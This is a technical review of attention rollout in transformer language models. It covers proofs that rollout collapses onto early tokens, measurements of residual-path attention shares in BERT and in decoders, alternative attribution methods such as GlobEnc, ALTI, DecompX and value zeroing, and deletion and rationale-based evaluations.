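*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a stack of causal attention layers without residual connections, rollout concentrates on the first token as layers are added. To see why, imagine a random walk that starts at an output position in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each next position with probability equal to its attention weight. Entry (i, j) of the rollout matrix R is the probability that a walk starting at i ends at input token j. In a decoder, the walk can only stay where it is or move towards the beginning, so it can't leave the first token once it gets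 there.

The proof needs every allowed attention weight to exceed some fixed number ε above zero. Wu and colleagues guarantee this by assuming limits on the query, key and value matrices, which keep the scores that go into the softmax within a fixed range. In every layer, a walk at position j or later then has a probability of at least (j − 1)ε of moving to one of the j − 1 tokens before j, and after that it can never return to j or later. The weight on token j therefore shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (j − 1)ε)^L, up to a constant factor, for every token except the first.

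The result extends to two other masks. With a sliding window, each position attends only to itself and the w − 1 positions before it. All the weight still ends up on the first token, but more slowly, because the last of n positions needs at least (n − 1)/(w − 1) layers, rounded up, to reach it. For 1,001 tokens and a window of 101, that is 10 layers. With a prefix mask, the first K tokens can attend to one another in both directions, and the rest of the text is causal. The weight then ends up spread across those K tokens, and each one's share stays above zero.

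In all these cases, the weight always ends up on tokens that the walk can reach from every position, directly or through other positions. Wu and colleagues call these tokens center nodes. Every token is a center node in a bidirectional encoder or a masked diffusion model with full attention, so the weight need not concentrate on any particular token. In a block diffusion model, the center nodes are the tokens in the first block, so the weight ends up there.

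Wu and colleagues connect the theorem to attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention while contributing little content. Earlier experiments had found sinks on the first token under a sliding window and on all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask, and these tokens are the center nodes. The match suggests a connection, but the theorem is about the product of the layers. Perfectly even attention leads to the same collapse without a sink in any layer, so the theorem doesn't explain why single layers put so much weight on the first token.

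Some evidence suggests that the effect also influences models' outputs. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the label of a matching item in a list, with the answer equally likely at every position. In the test lists, the same item appeared twice and only one copy had the correct label. Adding layers shifted accuracy in favor of lists where the earlier copy had the correct label.

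### Counting routes

Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting routes through a decoder with L layers. At each layer, a route can only stay at the same position or move to a later one. The number of routes to the answer position from a token d places before it is therefore the number of ways to choose L − 1 items from d + L − 1. In a model with 28 layers, the answer position has one route from itself, 28 from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back.

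If every step had the same weight c, the rollout score would be c^L times the number of routes, and for distant tokens it would grow roughly as the 27th power of the distance. Jin and colleagues call this assumption "a structural null", because each row of a real attention matrix sums to 1, so a position that attends to more tokens must give each one less weight. Their own method, RIFT, which scores a token by its strongest single route, gives every token the same score under this assumption. In an encoder, every pair of tokens has the same number of routes, so counting routes does not favor any token.

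Many decoders also reduce attention with distance, which counteracts the larger number of routes from earlier positions. ALiBi, for example, lowers each position's attention score by a fixed amount m per place of distance. Wu and colleagues multiply the number of routes by the decay in attention along them, and find a peak about (L − 1)/(e^m − 1) places before the output position. With m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, that is about 9 places back for 12 layers and 22 for 28. They derive the profile only up to constant factors, so the formula is a better guide to which way the peak moves than to its exact position. More layers move it towards the beginning of the sequence, and a steeper penalty moves it towards the end.

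### Whether the residual path prevents collapse

Trained decoders do not collapse completely onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. The obvious suspect is the residual path, which their theorem leaves out. Herasimchyk and colleagues put it back, with their layer-dependent attention share λ. Under similar assumptions about bounded weights, they prove that the outcome depends on the sum of the attention shares over all layers:

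- If the sum grows without limit as layers are added, R collapses onto the first token. The weight on token j is at most exp(−(j − 1)ε · Σλ).
- If the sum stays finite, every position keeps some weight on its own token forever.

λ is the probability that the walk follows the attention weights in a given layer instead of staying put, and the sum is the expected number of times it does so. If that number grows without limit, the walk is certain to reach the first token eventually.

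If the attention share λ is the same in every layer, its sum over layers is infinite, however small λ is, so standard rollout collapses. Rollout also collapses if λ = 1/ℓ in layer ℓ, because the sum is still infinite even though the share falls to zero. If the shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they sum to 1, and every position keeps at least about 29 percent of its weight on its own token, however many layers follow.

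Herasimchyk and colleagues also have a result for finite depth. For any k, adding a layer never lowers the last position's total weight on the first k tokens. This requires the same condition as their result about lowering λ, that later positions attend to later parts of the text. The condition is plausible for attention averaged over many texts, and violations were rare in their averaged matrices. It can easily fail for a single text, for instance when a word near the end attends to a name in the first sentence.

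*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) analyzes the simplest case, where λ is the same in every layer and attention is spread evenly over all allowed positions. A decoder is roughly in this state before training, when its queries and keys are still random. Chowdhury derives an exact formula for the last row of R. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, ranking positions by their influence, measured with gradients, gave nearly the same order as the formula.

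In long texts, the formula gives a profile that rises steeply towards the beginning, with a separate spike at the last token. Chowdhury argues that the residual path resolves the open problem in this way. But the spike's weight is (1 − λ)^L, which for λ = ½ and 24 layers is about 6 parts in 100 million. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the spike would be about 85 times as high as its neighbor but contain almost none of the total weight. As Herasimchyk and colleagues point out, if the length of the text is fixed and the depth increases, the spike vanishes and the first token receives all the weight. A constant λ only delays this collapse.

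### Even attention with three tokens

With Chowdhury's formula, one can follow the earlier three-token decoder with even attention beyond two layers. At λ = ½, the last position has these weights after L layers:

- first token: 1 − 2(¾)^L + (⅔)^L
- second token: 2(¾)^L − 2(⅔)^L
- third token: (⅔)^L

The table compares them with an encoder in which every position attends evenly to all three tokens.

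| Layers | Last row, causal decoder | Last row, bidirectional encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.319, 0.236, 0.444 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.732, 0.180, 0.088 | 0.328, 0.328, 0.344 |
| 12 | 0.944, 0.048, 0.008 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 24 | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

After two layers, the last token still has the largest weight in both models because of the residual path. After 12 layers, rollout assigns 94 percent of the weight to the first token in the decoder, even though the last position attended equally to all three tokens in every layer. In the encoder, each token has one third of the weight.

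The attention weights in this example don't depend on the words, so replacing all three words would leave both rows unchanged. A rollout that gives 94 percent to the first token of a real prompt may therefore not be evidence that the model used that token.

Longer texts behave in the same way. When the walk follows even attention, it moves on average halfway back to the first token. At λ = ½ it does so in half of the layers, so its expected distance from the first token shrinks by a quarter per layer. After 24 layers, a walk that starts at the last of 2,048 tokens is on average only about 2 places from the first token. With λ = 0.2 it is about 163 places away, so the result again depends heavily on the assumed attention share.

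### How far the proofs reach

Every real model has finitely many layers, so its attention shares have a finite sum. The theorem of Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore doesn't distinguish existing models that collapse from those that don't. They state that the theorem doesn't show whether the shares measured in trained models would still have a finite sum if depth increased without limit.

At realistic depths, the collapse that the proofs guarantee can also be extremely slow. Take 1,000 tokens, 28 layers and λ = ½, and suppose the scores going into the softmax may differ by up to 10 within a row. Then ε in the proof is about 5 in 100 million, and the proof guarantees only that the last token's weight is at most 0.999. If attention were spread evenly, the actual weight would be about 4 in a billion. The proofs establish the direction of the drift, but measuring how far it has gone in a particular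 model requires computing R.

Softmax guarantees the positive attention weights that the proofs assume. But a head can concentrate nearly all its attention on one token and leave the others with weights too small to have a practical effect within a few dozen layers. Wu and colleagues note that, in experiments, attention sinks weaken when softmax is replaced with a function that can output exact zeros and so cut connections entirely.

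All of these results also concern a model of propagation, not the network. Herasimchyk et al. and Chowdhury restore the residual path but keep rollout's other omissions. A trained decoder can answer a question about a name in the middle of a long prompt even when its rollout gives that name almost no weight. In that case, the collapse is a property of the matrix product, and the name influenced the answer in a way the product doesn't represent.

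## Measurements of the residual path and value vectors

How fast a rollout collapses depends heavily on the attention share λ. Several groups have measured λ and the lengths of the value vectors by recording the vectors inside trained models. In BERT, the measured λ is below 0.2, much less than the 0.5 used in standard rollout.

### Vector lengths and context mixing in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues published the earliest of these measurements, on value vectors, in 2020. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and recorded the length of each token's vector after the value and output projections. On average, the standard deviation of these lengths within a head was 22 percent of the mean. In the head with the widest spread, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

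The error from ignoring vector length depends on how length correlates with attention weight. For ordinary words, the rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, −1 for opposite ones) was −0.06, so ignoring length adds nearly random error. The correlation was −0.69 for SEP and −0.34 for CLS. The vectors of these tokens tend to be shortest when they receive the most attention, so rollout systematically overstates their influence. Rollout also overstates common words such as "the", because they tend to have shorter vectors but receive about as much attention as rarer words. A word's frequency rank, counted from the most common word down, had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight.

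The 2021 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues compares what attention brings in with what the residual path keeps. For position i, let cᵢ be the sum of all the vectors that attention brings from other positions, and sᵢ the sum of what the position keeps of its own, both after normalisation. The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

rᵢ = ‖cᵢ‖ / (‖cᵢ‖ + ‖sᵢ‖)

The table shows how the average ratio falls as the calculation includes more of the layer. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained differently.

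| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and a residual path at one half (standard rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Actual vectors and residual path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Actual vectors, residual path and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In rollout's matrix M, the weight a position gives to other tokens is λ times its attention to them. In BERT, 97.1 percent of a position's attention goes to other tokens, so a ratio of 18.8 percent corresponds to a λ of about 0.19. For RoBERTa, λ is about 0.17. The earlier examples with λ = 0.2 are therefore closer to BERT than those with the standard λ.

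Even a corrected constant would fit badly because the ratio varies so much. In BERT-base, it ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent for individual tokens in individual layers, and it tended to fall with depth. It also fell with model size, from 37 percent in a tiny BERT to 15 percent in BERT-large.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for the cause in the projections, which by a rough estimate shrink a typical vector in BERT-base to 0.88 of its length. That alone would lower λ only to 0.47. A second cause is that attention puts much of its weight on tokens with short vectors, such as SEP. Averaging vectors that point in different directions also shortens the result, and normalisation then reduces attention's share a little further.

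These figures seem to contradict the gradient-based measurement in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. Rollout overstates what a position keeps if judged by the gradient measure, but understates it if judged by the context-mixing ratio. Kobayashi and colleagues object that gradients ignore the length of the input vectors. Part of the gap probably also comes from how the two measures combine the other tokens' contributions. The gradient measure adds the lengths of the contributions, whereas the context-mixing ratio adds the vectors and then takes the length of the sum. A hundred vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions total 100 by the first method and about 10 by the second. The "true" attention share therefore depends partly on how it is defined.

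### Better matrices in the same product

One way to use such measurements is to keep rollout's multiplication and replace M. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, did this for encoders. They start from the vector that position j contributes to position i, including the residual path when i = j:

zᵢⱼ = Σₕ αₕ(i, j) · xⱼWₕ + (xᵢ if i = j)

They pass this vector through both of the layer's normalisations, g₁ and g₂, and use the length of the result as the matrix entry:

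Cᵢⱼ = ‖g₂(g₁(zᵢⱼ))‖

The feed-forward network affects the calculation only by changing the spread that g₂ divides by. The product C_L ⋯ C₁ then replaces R.

Modarressi and colleagues tested the repair in stages on BERT-base to see which part of it matters. They compared the CLS row with gradient saliency, which scores each input token by the gradient of the correct answer's score multiplied by the token's input vector. The table gives average rank correlations on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain).

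| Matrices in the product | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual at one half (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual at one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
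| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Correcting only the residual path helps, but on SST-2 and MNLI correcting only the vector lengths helps more, and correcting both works much better than either alone. Adding a real component of the layer can also make the scores worse, as the fifth row shows. Each normalisation multiplies a few entries of the vector by unusually large or small learned factors, and in BERT the two normalisations' factors largely offset each other. Including only one normalisation therefore leaves the distortion in place.

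The results also support multiplying the matrices across layers. On SST-2, GlobEnc's matrix from the last layer alone had a correlation of 0.41 with saliency, compared with 0.77 for the product over all layers. Plain rollout therefore did poorly on these tasks more because of the matrices it multiplied than because it multiplied them. But saliency is only an estimate of influence, and both it and GlobEnc depend on vector lengths, which could explain some of their agreement.

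Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected that length ignores direction. Their method, ALTI, asks how close each contribution comes to the output of the attention block. Let yᵢ be that output and tᵢⱼ the part of it that comes from position j. The matrix entry is

Cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − tᵢⱼ‖₁), divided by the sum of these values over all j

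The subscript 1 stands for the Manhattan length, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues chose it because a few very large entries dominate the ordinary (Euclidean) length.

Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0), which add up to an output of (4, 0). The output's Manhattan length is 4, and the contributions are at Manhattan distances of 2, 3 and 5 from the output. ALTI subtracts each distance from 4 and sets negative results to zero. The scores are therefore 2, 1 and 0, which give shares of two thirds, one third and zero. Shares based on Euclidean length would be 49, 35 and 16 percent, so the third token would get a positive share even though its contribution points in the opposite direction to the output. ALTI gives that token a share of zero, which doesn't show that its contribution opposes the output.

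In a deletion test on BERT with SST-2, removing the tokens that ALTI scored highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.317 on average, compared with 0.223 for the best gradient method, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for plain rollout. ALTI also had the best scores on the other three datasets and on two other encoders. Most of the gain came from taking direction into account. ALTI still reached 0.300 with Euclidean distance in place of Manhattan distance, while multiplying matrices of plain vector lengths, with only the first normalisation, gave 0.134. The second normalisation was decisive for GlobEnc but made almost no difference to ALTI, so GlobEnc's sensitivity to it seems to come from scoring by length alone.

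### Dropping the product

GlobEnc and ALTI still reduce each contribution to a single number before multiplying across layers, so the product loses information about what kind of content moves through them. Suppose a position's vector is (3, 1), of which "key" supplied (3, 0) and "cabinets" (0, 1). If a head in the next layer reads only the second entry, everything it passes on comes from "cabinets", but a product of lengths would still attribute three quarters of it to "key".

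Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by not multiplying scores at all. They keep every position's vector as a sum of separate vectors, one for each input token, and carry all of them through the network. If xⱼ(k) is the part of position j's vector that comes from input token k, the attention step turns these parts into

zᵢ(k) = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕ(i, j) · xⱼ(k)Wₕ

The residual path then adds xᵢ(k), and normalisation acts on each part as described earlier. Constant terms don't come from any token, so the method divides them among the tokens, giving larger shares to parts that are long and lie along the same line as the constant.

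The feed-forward network requires a more debatable choice. For each entry, DecompX divides the output of the network's nonlinear function by its input and multiplies every token's part by that ratio, so the parts still add up exactly to the output. If "key" contributes 3 to an entry and "cabinets" contributes −4, the input is −1. GELU, the function BERT uses, turns −1 into about −0.16, so the ratio is 0.16 and the parts become 0.48 and −0.63. On its own, the 3 from "key" would have passed through almost unchanged. Other ways of splitting the output between the tokens would also add up exactly.

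DecompX also carries the parts through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative score for each possible answer. Like rollout, it treats the attention weights as fixed, so its scores omit any influence a token has by directing attention to another token.

Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. On SST-2 it was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.307 for GlobEnc, and on MNLI 0.703, 0.515 and 0.498. Much of this lead came from the classifier, since removing it hurt DecompX more than removing any other component. A fairer test of the product compares DecompX without the classifier to GlobEnc with a feed-forward network added. DecompX still scored higher, and it stayed ahead of GlobEnc even without the feed-forward network and the constant terms. The product evidently loses information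 that matters for the prediction.

DecompX needs more memory than rollout because it stores a vector for each pair of tokens instead of a single number. For 128 tokens in BERT-base, rollout stores 16,384 numbers, while DecompX stores a 768-entry vector for each pair, or 12.6 million numbers in total.

### Measured attention shares in causal decoders

Herasimchyk and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive measurements for decoders, covering ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. Five (Falcon-RW, two sizes of MPT and two of BLOOM) use ALiBi, the fixed penalty on distance described earlier. The other five (Qwen3, SmolLM3 and three sizes of Qwen2.5) use RoPE, which encodes position by rotating the query and key vectors.

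In each layer, let X be the table of vectors on the residual path and Y the output of attention. The attention share is

λ = (‖X + Y‖ + ‖Y‖ − ‖X‖) / (2‖X + Y‖)

with ‖·‖ the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is a Shapley value with two players and the length of their sum as the payoff. Attention contributes ‖Y‖ if it comes first and ‖X + Y‖ − ‖X‖ if it comes second. The formula averages the two and divides by the total.

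Suppose the residual vector has length 3 and the attention output has length 1. λ is 0.25 if they point the same way, 0.18 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions, because attention then only shortens the result. A simpler formula, ‖Y‖ / (‖X‖ + ‖Y‖), gives 0.25 in all three cases.

Herasimchyk and colleagues used the measured shares to predict how much each position in a text influences the next token, averaged over a corpus. For the ALiBi models, they replaced standard rollout's attention matrices with ones built only from the causal mask and the distance penalty, ignoring the words. This is impossible with RoPE, where position acts only through the queries and keys, so for those models they used ALTI-style contributions averaged over many texts. They then multiplied the matrices across layers with no residual path (λ = 1), with λ = ½, and with each layer's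 measured λ.

They measured each input vector's influence as the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to that vector, then averaged this over the corpus at each position. The resulting profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end of the text than in the middle. The distance between a predicted and a measured profile is how far, on average, influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. They tested ten models on three corpora, which gave 30 settings, all with texts of 256 tokens.

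| Measured influence | λ = 1 | λ = ½ | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 256 tokens, 30 settings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Blank-out, 256 tokens, ten models | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Gradients, 2,048 tokens, ten models | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

At 256 tokens, a distance of 0.60 means moving the weight by about 153 positions on average, and a distance of 0.09 means moving it by about 23. The measured λ gave the closest profile in all 30 settings, with distances from 0.02 to 0.19. Fixing the residual path at one half was hardly better than leaving it out, because in models this deep both choices put most of the weight near the first token.

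The blank-out check in the second row sets one token's input vector to zero and records how much the score of the originally predicted token changes, without using gradients. The two reference measures differ by 0.06 on average, so a prediction within 0.10 of either is about as good as one could expect.

The advantage over λ = ½ nearly disappeared at 2,048 tokens for the smaller MPT and BLOOM models, where the distances were 0.18 against 0.16 for MPT and 0.15 against 0.14 for BLOOM. The advantage also depends on the formula for λ. Across the ten models on one corpus, the simpler formula gave a mean distance of 0.24 instead of 0.10. The simpler formula was worse for every RoPE model but better for three of the five ALiBi models.

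Herasimchyk and colleagues also multiplied the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. They used measurements of the unmodified models to predict how this would shift influence between the first and last tenth of the text. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted shifts were usually too large. For the smaller BLOOM, weakening attention was predicted to move 8.4 percentage points of influence to the last tenth, but the measured change was 2.3 points.

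These results concern average position profiles, which are not what most users of rollout want to know. With the ALiBi matrices, all texts of the same length get the same scores, whatever their words. If the answer to a question is equally likely to appear anywhere in a prompt, the average profile is flat, and a method that gives every token the same score matches it perfectly without identifying the answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues present their work as an account of position bias and do not test whether measured shares improve the ranking of tokens within one prompt. Jin and colleagues take up that question.

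### What is missing for diffusion language models

The tests of GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX all used BERT or related bidirectional encoders (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA). Modarressi and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to evaluate DecompX on GPT-2. The profile distances come only from causal decoders. Masked diffusion models use the same attention mask as the encoders but are closer to the decoders in size and layer design, so neither set of measurements can be assumed to apply to them.

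No measurement of λ appears to have been published for LLaDA or for Dream, a diffusion model that started from the weights of the autoregressive Qwen2.5. The two models might need different values. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that neighboring tokens have very similar vectors in LLaDA's early layers, while Dream still behaves much like Qwen2.5, including a similarly large drop in performance when layers are skipped.

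*Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. They trained small masked diffusion models (about 337 million parameters) in which each layer learns how strongly to add its update at each token. In an ordinary transformer this strength is always 1. In a version with two parallel residual streams, they replaced the learned strengths with one average for masked tokens and another for visible ones. With half the tokens masked, this raised the model's loss (average prediction error) by 0.200. Swapping strengths between tokens of the same kind did more damage than averaging them, so the model depends on each token having its own value. This dependence was strongest for visible tokens in early layers and for masked tokens in late ones.

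This suggests that a single λ per layer would be too coarse for these models. But the learned strength is not the same as λ, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors, and a standard model such as LLaDA does not learn such a strength. Alimaskina and colleagues found that autoregressive models with the same design also perform worse without their token-specific strengths, so the effect is not specific to diffusion.

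How λ might change during denoising is also unclear. In the middle and later layers of BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues measured a context-mixing ratio of 19 to 30 percent for [MASK] tokens, compared with 15 to 20 percent overall. If diffusion models behave similarly, attention should count for more in the early steps, when most tokens are masks. But *DiLaDiff* (2026) reports that in its text decoder, which can also attend to a compressed representation of the whole text, self-attention contributed less as the share of masked tokens rose, while attention to the compressed representation contributed more. Neither study settles the question for LLaDA, because BERT's inputs contain far fewer masks and LLaDA has no compressed representation to attend to.

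## Deletion tests on bidirectional text encoders

Measurements inside a model show where rollout's matrices are inaccurate, but not whether the errors change which tokens rank highest. To check that, researchers alter the input and compare the change in the model's output with rollout's scores. In such tests on text encoders, rollout did well on one small model in 2020 but has mostly done badly on pretrained models since.

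### The 2020 experiment

Abnar and Zuidema ran their deletion test, blank-out, on the six-layer verb-number model. The test replaces each token in turn with UNK, a placeholder for unknown words, and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. For 2,000 test sentences, they computed the rank correlation between these changes and the scores in the CLS row. The table gives the averages. For rollout and flow, each layer's column covers all layers up to that one.

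| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

When correlations were measured against input gradients instead of blank-out, the last-layer values were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow was more reliable than rollout, although its advantage in the blank-out comparison had disappeared by the fifth layer.

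Rollout has a large lead over raw attention only when the raw attention comes from the last layer. In the first layer, where each vector still represents its own token, raw attention reached 0.69, almost as high as rollout. For this model and task, multiplying the attention matrices across layers therefore added little.

The first column also shows how sensitive the correlation is to the rank of a single token. First-layer rollout adds the residual path to raw attention, which raises the CLS token's own entry and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The whole fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must therefore come from CLS moving up the ranking. In a ten-token sentence, moving one token from last place to first reduces a perfect correlation to 0.45. The residual path contributes less to CLS's own weight as layers are added, so part of rollout's later rise to 0.71 may come from CLS moving back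 down rather than from better tracing of the words.

Rollout's results on individual sentences were mixed. In "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, rollout gave high weight to the subject "article", and changing it to "articles" flipped the prediction. But rollout also gave high weight to "systems", which has no grammatical bearing on the verb. In a sentence that the model got wrong, rollout gave high weight to a noun that was not the subject. Changing that noun also flipped the prediction, so the noun probably caused the error.

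### From a small model to pretrained ones

Abnar and Zuidema also tried DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned (trained further) to judge the sentiment of film reviews. On 100 examples, the last-layer correlations with input gradients averaged 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviation across examples was about 0.2, so each average is uncertain by about 0.02 and the differences between the methods are barely distinguishable from chance.

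Rollout had scored 0.54 against gradients on the small model. The difference in task might explain the lower score on DistilBERT, because sentiment can depend on many words while verb number depends on one. Gradients might also be a poorer standard for DistilBERT, for which the paper gives no blank-out results. Or pretraining might produce attention patterns that rollout handles badly.

A later study, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, helps to separate these explanations because it again used grammatical agreement and blank-out, but with a pretrained model. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) collected 4,276 sentences in which one cue word determines the right form of a masked word, and used half for testing. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for instance, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose the right word in 96 percent of cases before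 fine-tuning and 99 percent after it, so it evidently used the cue.

The study's own method is value zeroing. To measure how much position i depends on token j in one layer, it sets j's value vector to zero in every head, leaves the attention weights unchanged and recomputes the layer's output at i. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs, which is zero if they point in the same direction:

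Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ″, xᵢ″ without j's value vector)

Because the comparison uses the output of the whole layer, it includes the feed-forward network, the residual path and both normalisations. Mohebbi and colleagues scaled each row to sum to 1 and multiplied the matrices across layers, as rollout does. They did the same with several other kinds of matrix, then compared the masked position's row in each result with blank-out scores.

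| Matrices in the product | BERT, pretrained | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights (rollout) | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Rollout fell from 0.71 to −0.10 on nearly the same task and test, so neither the task nor the use of gradients can be the main reason for its poor results on pretrained models. Fine-tuning on the agreement task didn't help.

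The most likely cause is that attention collects on tokens with little content. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plots rollout for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on two texts. The weight concentrates on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences look much alike. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements, which found short vectors for SEP. In "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", blanking out "pictures" lowered the fine-tuned model's probability of the correct word by 0.99. Value zeroing also ranked "pictures" highly, whereas the attention-based methods ranked CLS higher and the gradient methods ranked "hat" higher.

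Value zeroing has limits too. Like rollout, it holds the attention weights fixed. It is also a deletion method, which may help it agree with blank-out. Zeroing every token in every layer takes about as much computation as blank-out, which runs the model once per token. The practical advantage of value zeroing over blank-out is that it gives a map for each layer.

### Removing many tokens at once

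Most recent comparisons remove a growing share of the text. Han, Lee and Lee (*Contrast-CAT*, 2025) used BERT-base classifiers on four sets of reviews: Amazon products, Yelp businesses, single sentences about films (SST-2) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). They ranked each text's tokens by score, removed 10 to 90 percent of them and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. They did this once starting with the highest-scoring tokens and once starting with the lowest. A good ranking gives a large fall when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first and a small one when the lowest-scoring are. A random ranking gives about the same fall in either order.

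The comparison includes a modified form of rollout from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020). It resembles GAE, which Chefer and colleagues developed later, but multiplies each attention weight's gradient by the weight's relevance instead of by the weight itself. A weight's relevance is the share of the chosen answer's score that the method assigns to it when passing the score backwards through the network.

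| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.09 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.16 |
| Rollout | 0.33 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.13 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.46 / 0.09 | 0.47 / 0.06 | 0.43 / 0.22 | 0.46 / 0.06 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.70 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.15 | 0.74 / 0.05 |

The first number in each cell is the fall when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first, and the second is the fall when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first. Rollout did worse than last-layer attention on three of the four datasets and slightly better on IMDB. On SST-2, removing the tokens that rollout scored lowest caused a larger fall than removing those it scored highest. This agrees with the negative correlation between rollout and gradient saliency that Modarressi and colleagues found on the same task. Rollout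 still carries some information on the longer reviews, where the first number is two to three times the second.

Chefer and colleagues' version beat both rollout and last-layer attention on every dataset in both directions. As in the GlobEnc experiments, rollout's matrix product works better with other matrices than with plain attention weights.

The size of Contrast-CAT's lead is harder to interpret. The method generates many candidate maps for each text, runs a deletion test on them and averages only those that do best. Han and colleagues then score the result with another deletion test, so the method has an advantage over rollout.

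The scores of another baseline, which multiplies attention by its gradient, also call for caution. It scored 0.05 and 0.71 on Amazon, almost exactly the reverse of Contrast-CAT's result. A method with no information would have scored about the same in both directions, so this one apparently identified the important tokens but ranked them last. A reversed sign in the implementation would explain this. Rollout has no sign to reverse, but the case shows that a baseline can score poorly because of how someone coded it.

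### Comparison with human markings

Some studies compare scores with rationales, the words that people marked as justifying a label, instead of deleting tokens. Chefer and colleagues did this on 200 test reviews for a BERT-base classifier of film reviews. They selected the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens in each review and computed the F1 score, which combines the share of selected tokens that people had marked with the share of marked tokens that the method selected. Their own method scored higher than rollout and the other baselines at every number of tokens tested. In most of the examples they visualised, rollout concentrated on the SEP token.

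They also noticed that the human annotations they used as a standard favored certain methods for the wrong reason. Annotators had marked whole sentences, so a method that highlighted both positive and negative words could match the markings better than one that highlighted only the evidence for the predicted class.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared thirteen baselines, including rollout, on sentiment, grammatical acceptability and hate speech. The best baseline F1 scores were 0.350 on sentiment, 0.356 on acceptability and 0.396 on hate speech, so rollout scored no higher. The paper's own method, a small neural network, scored 0.398, 0.468 and 0.473. Its inputs are the attention between CLS and a token in both directions, separately for each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. Unlike rollout, it doesn't use attention from the lower layers. But it is trained on human rationales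 from two tasks and tested on the third, so it may simply have learned what kinds of words people mark.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on news sentences in which experts had marked biased wording. It compared rollout, last-layer attention and attention multiplied by its gradient, and none of the three was best across all the models.

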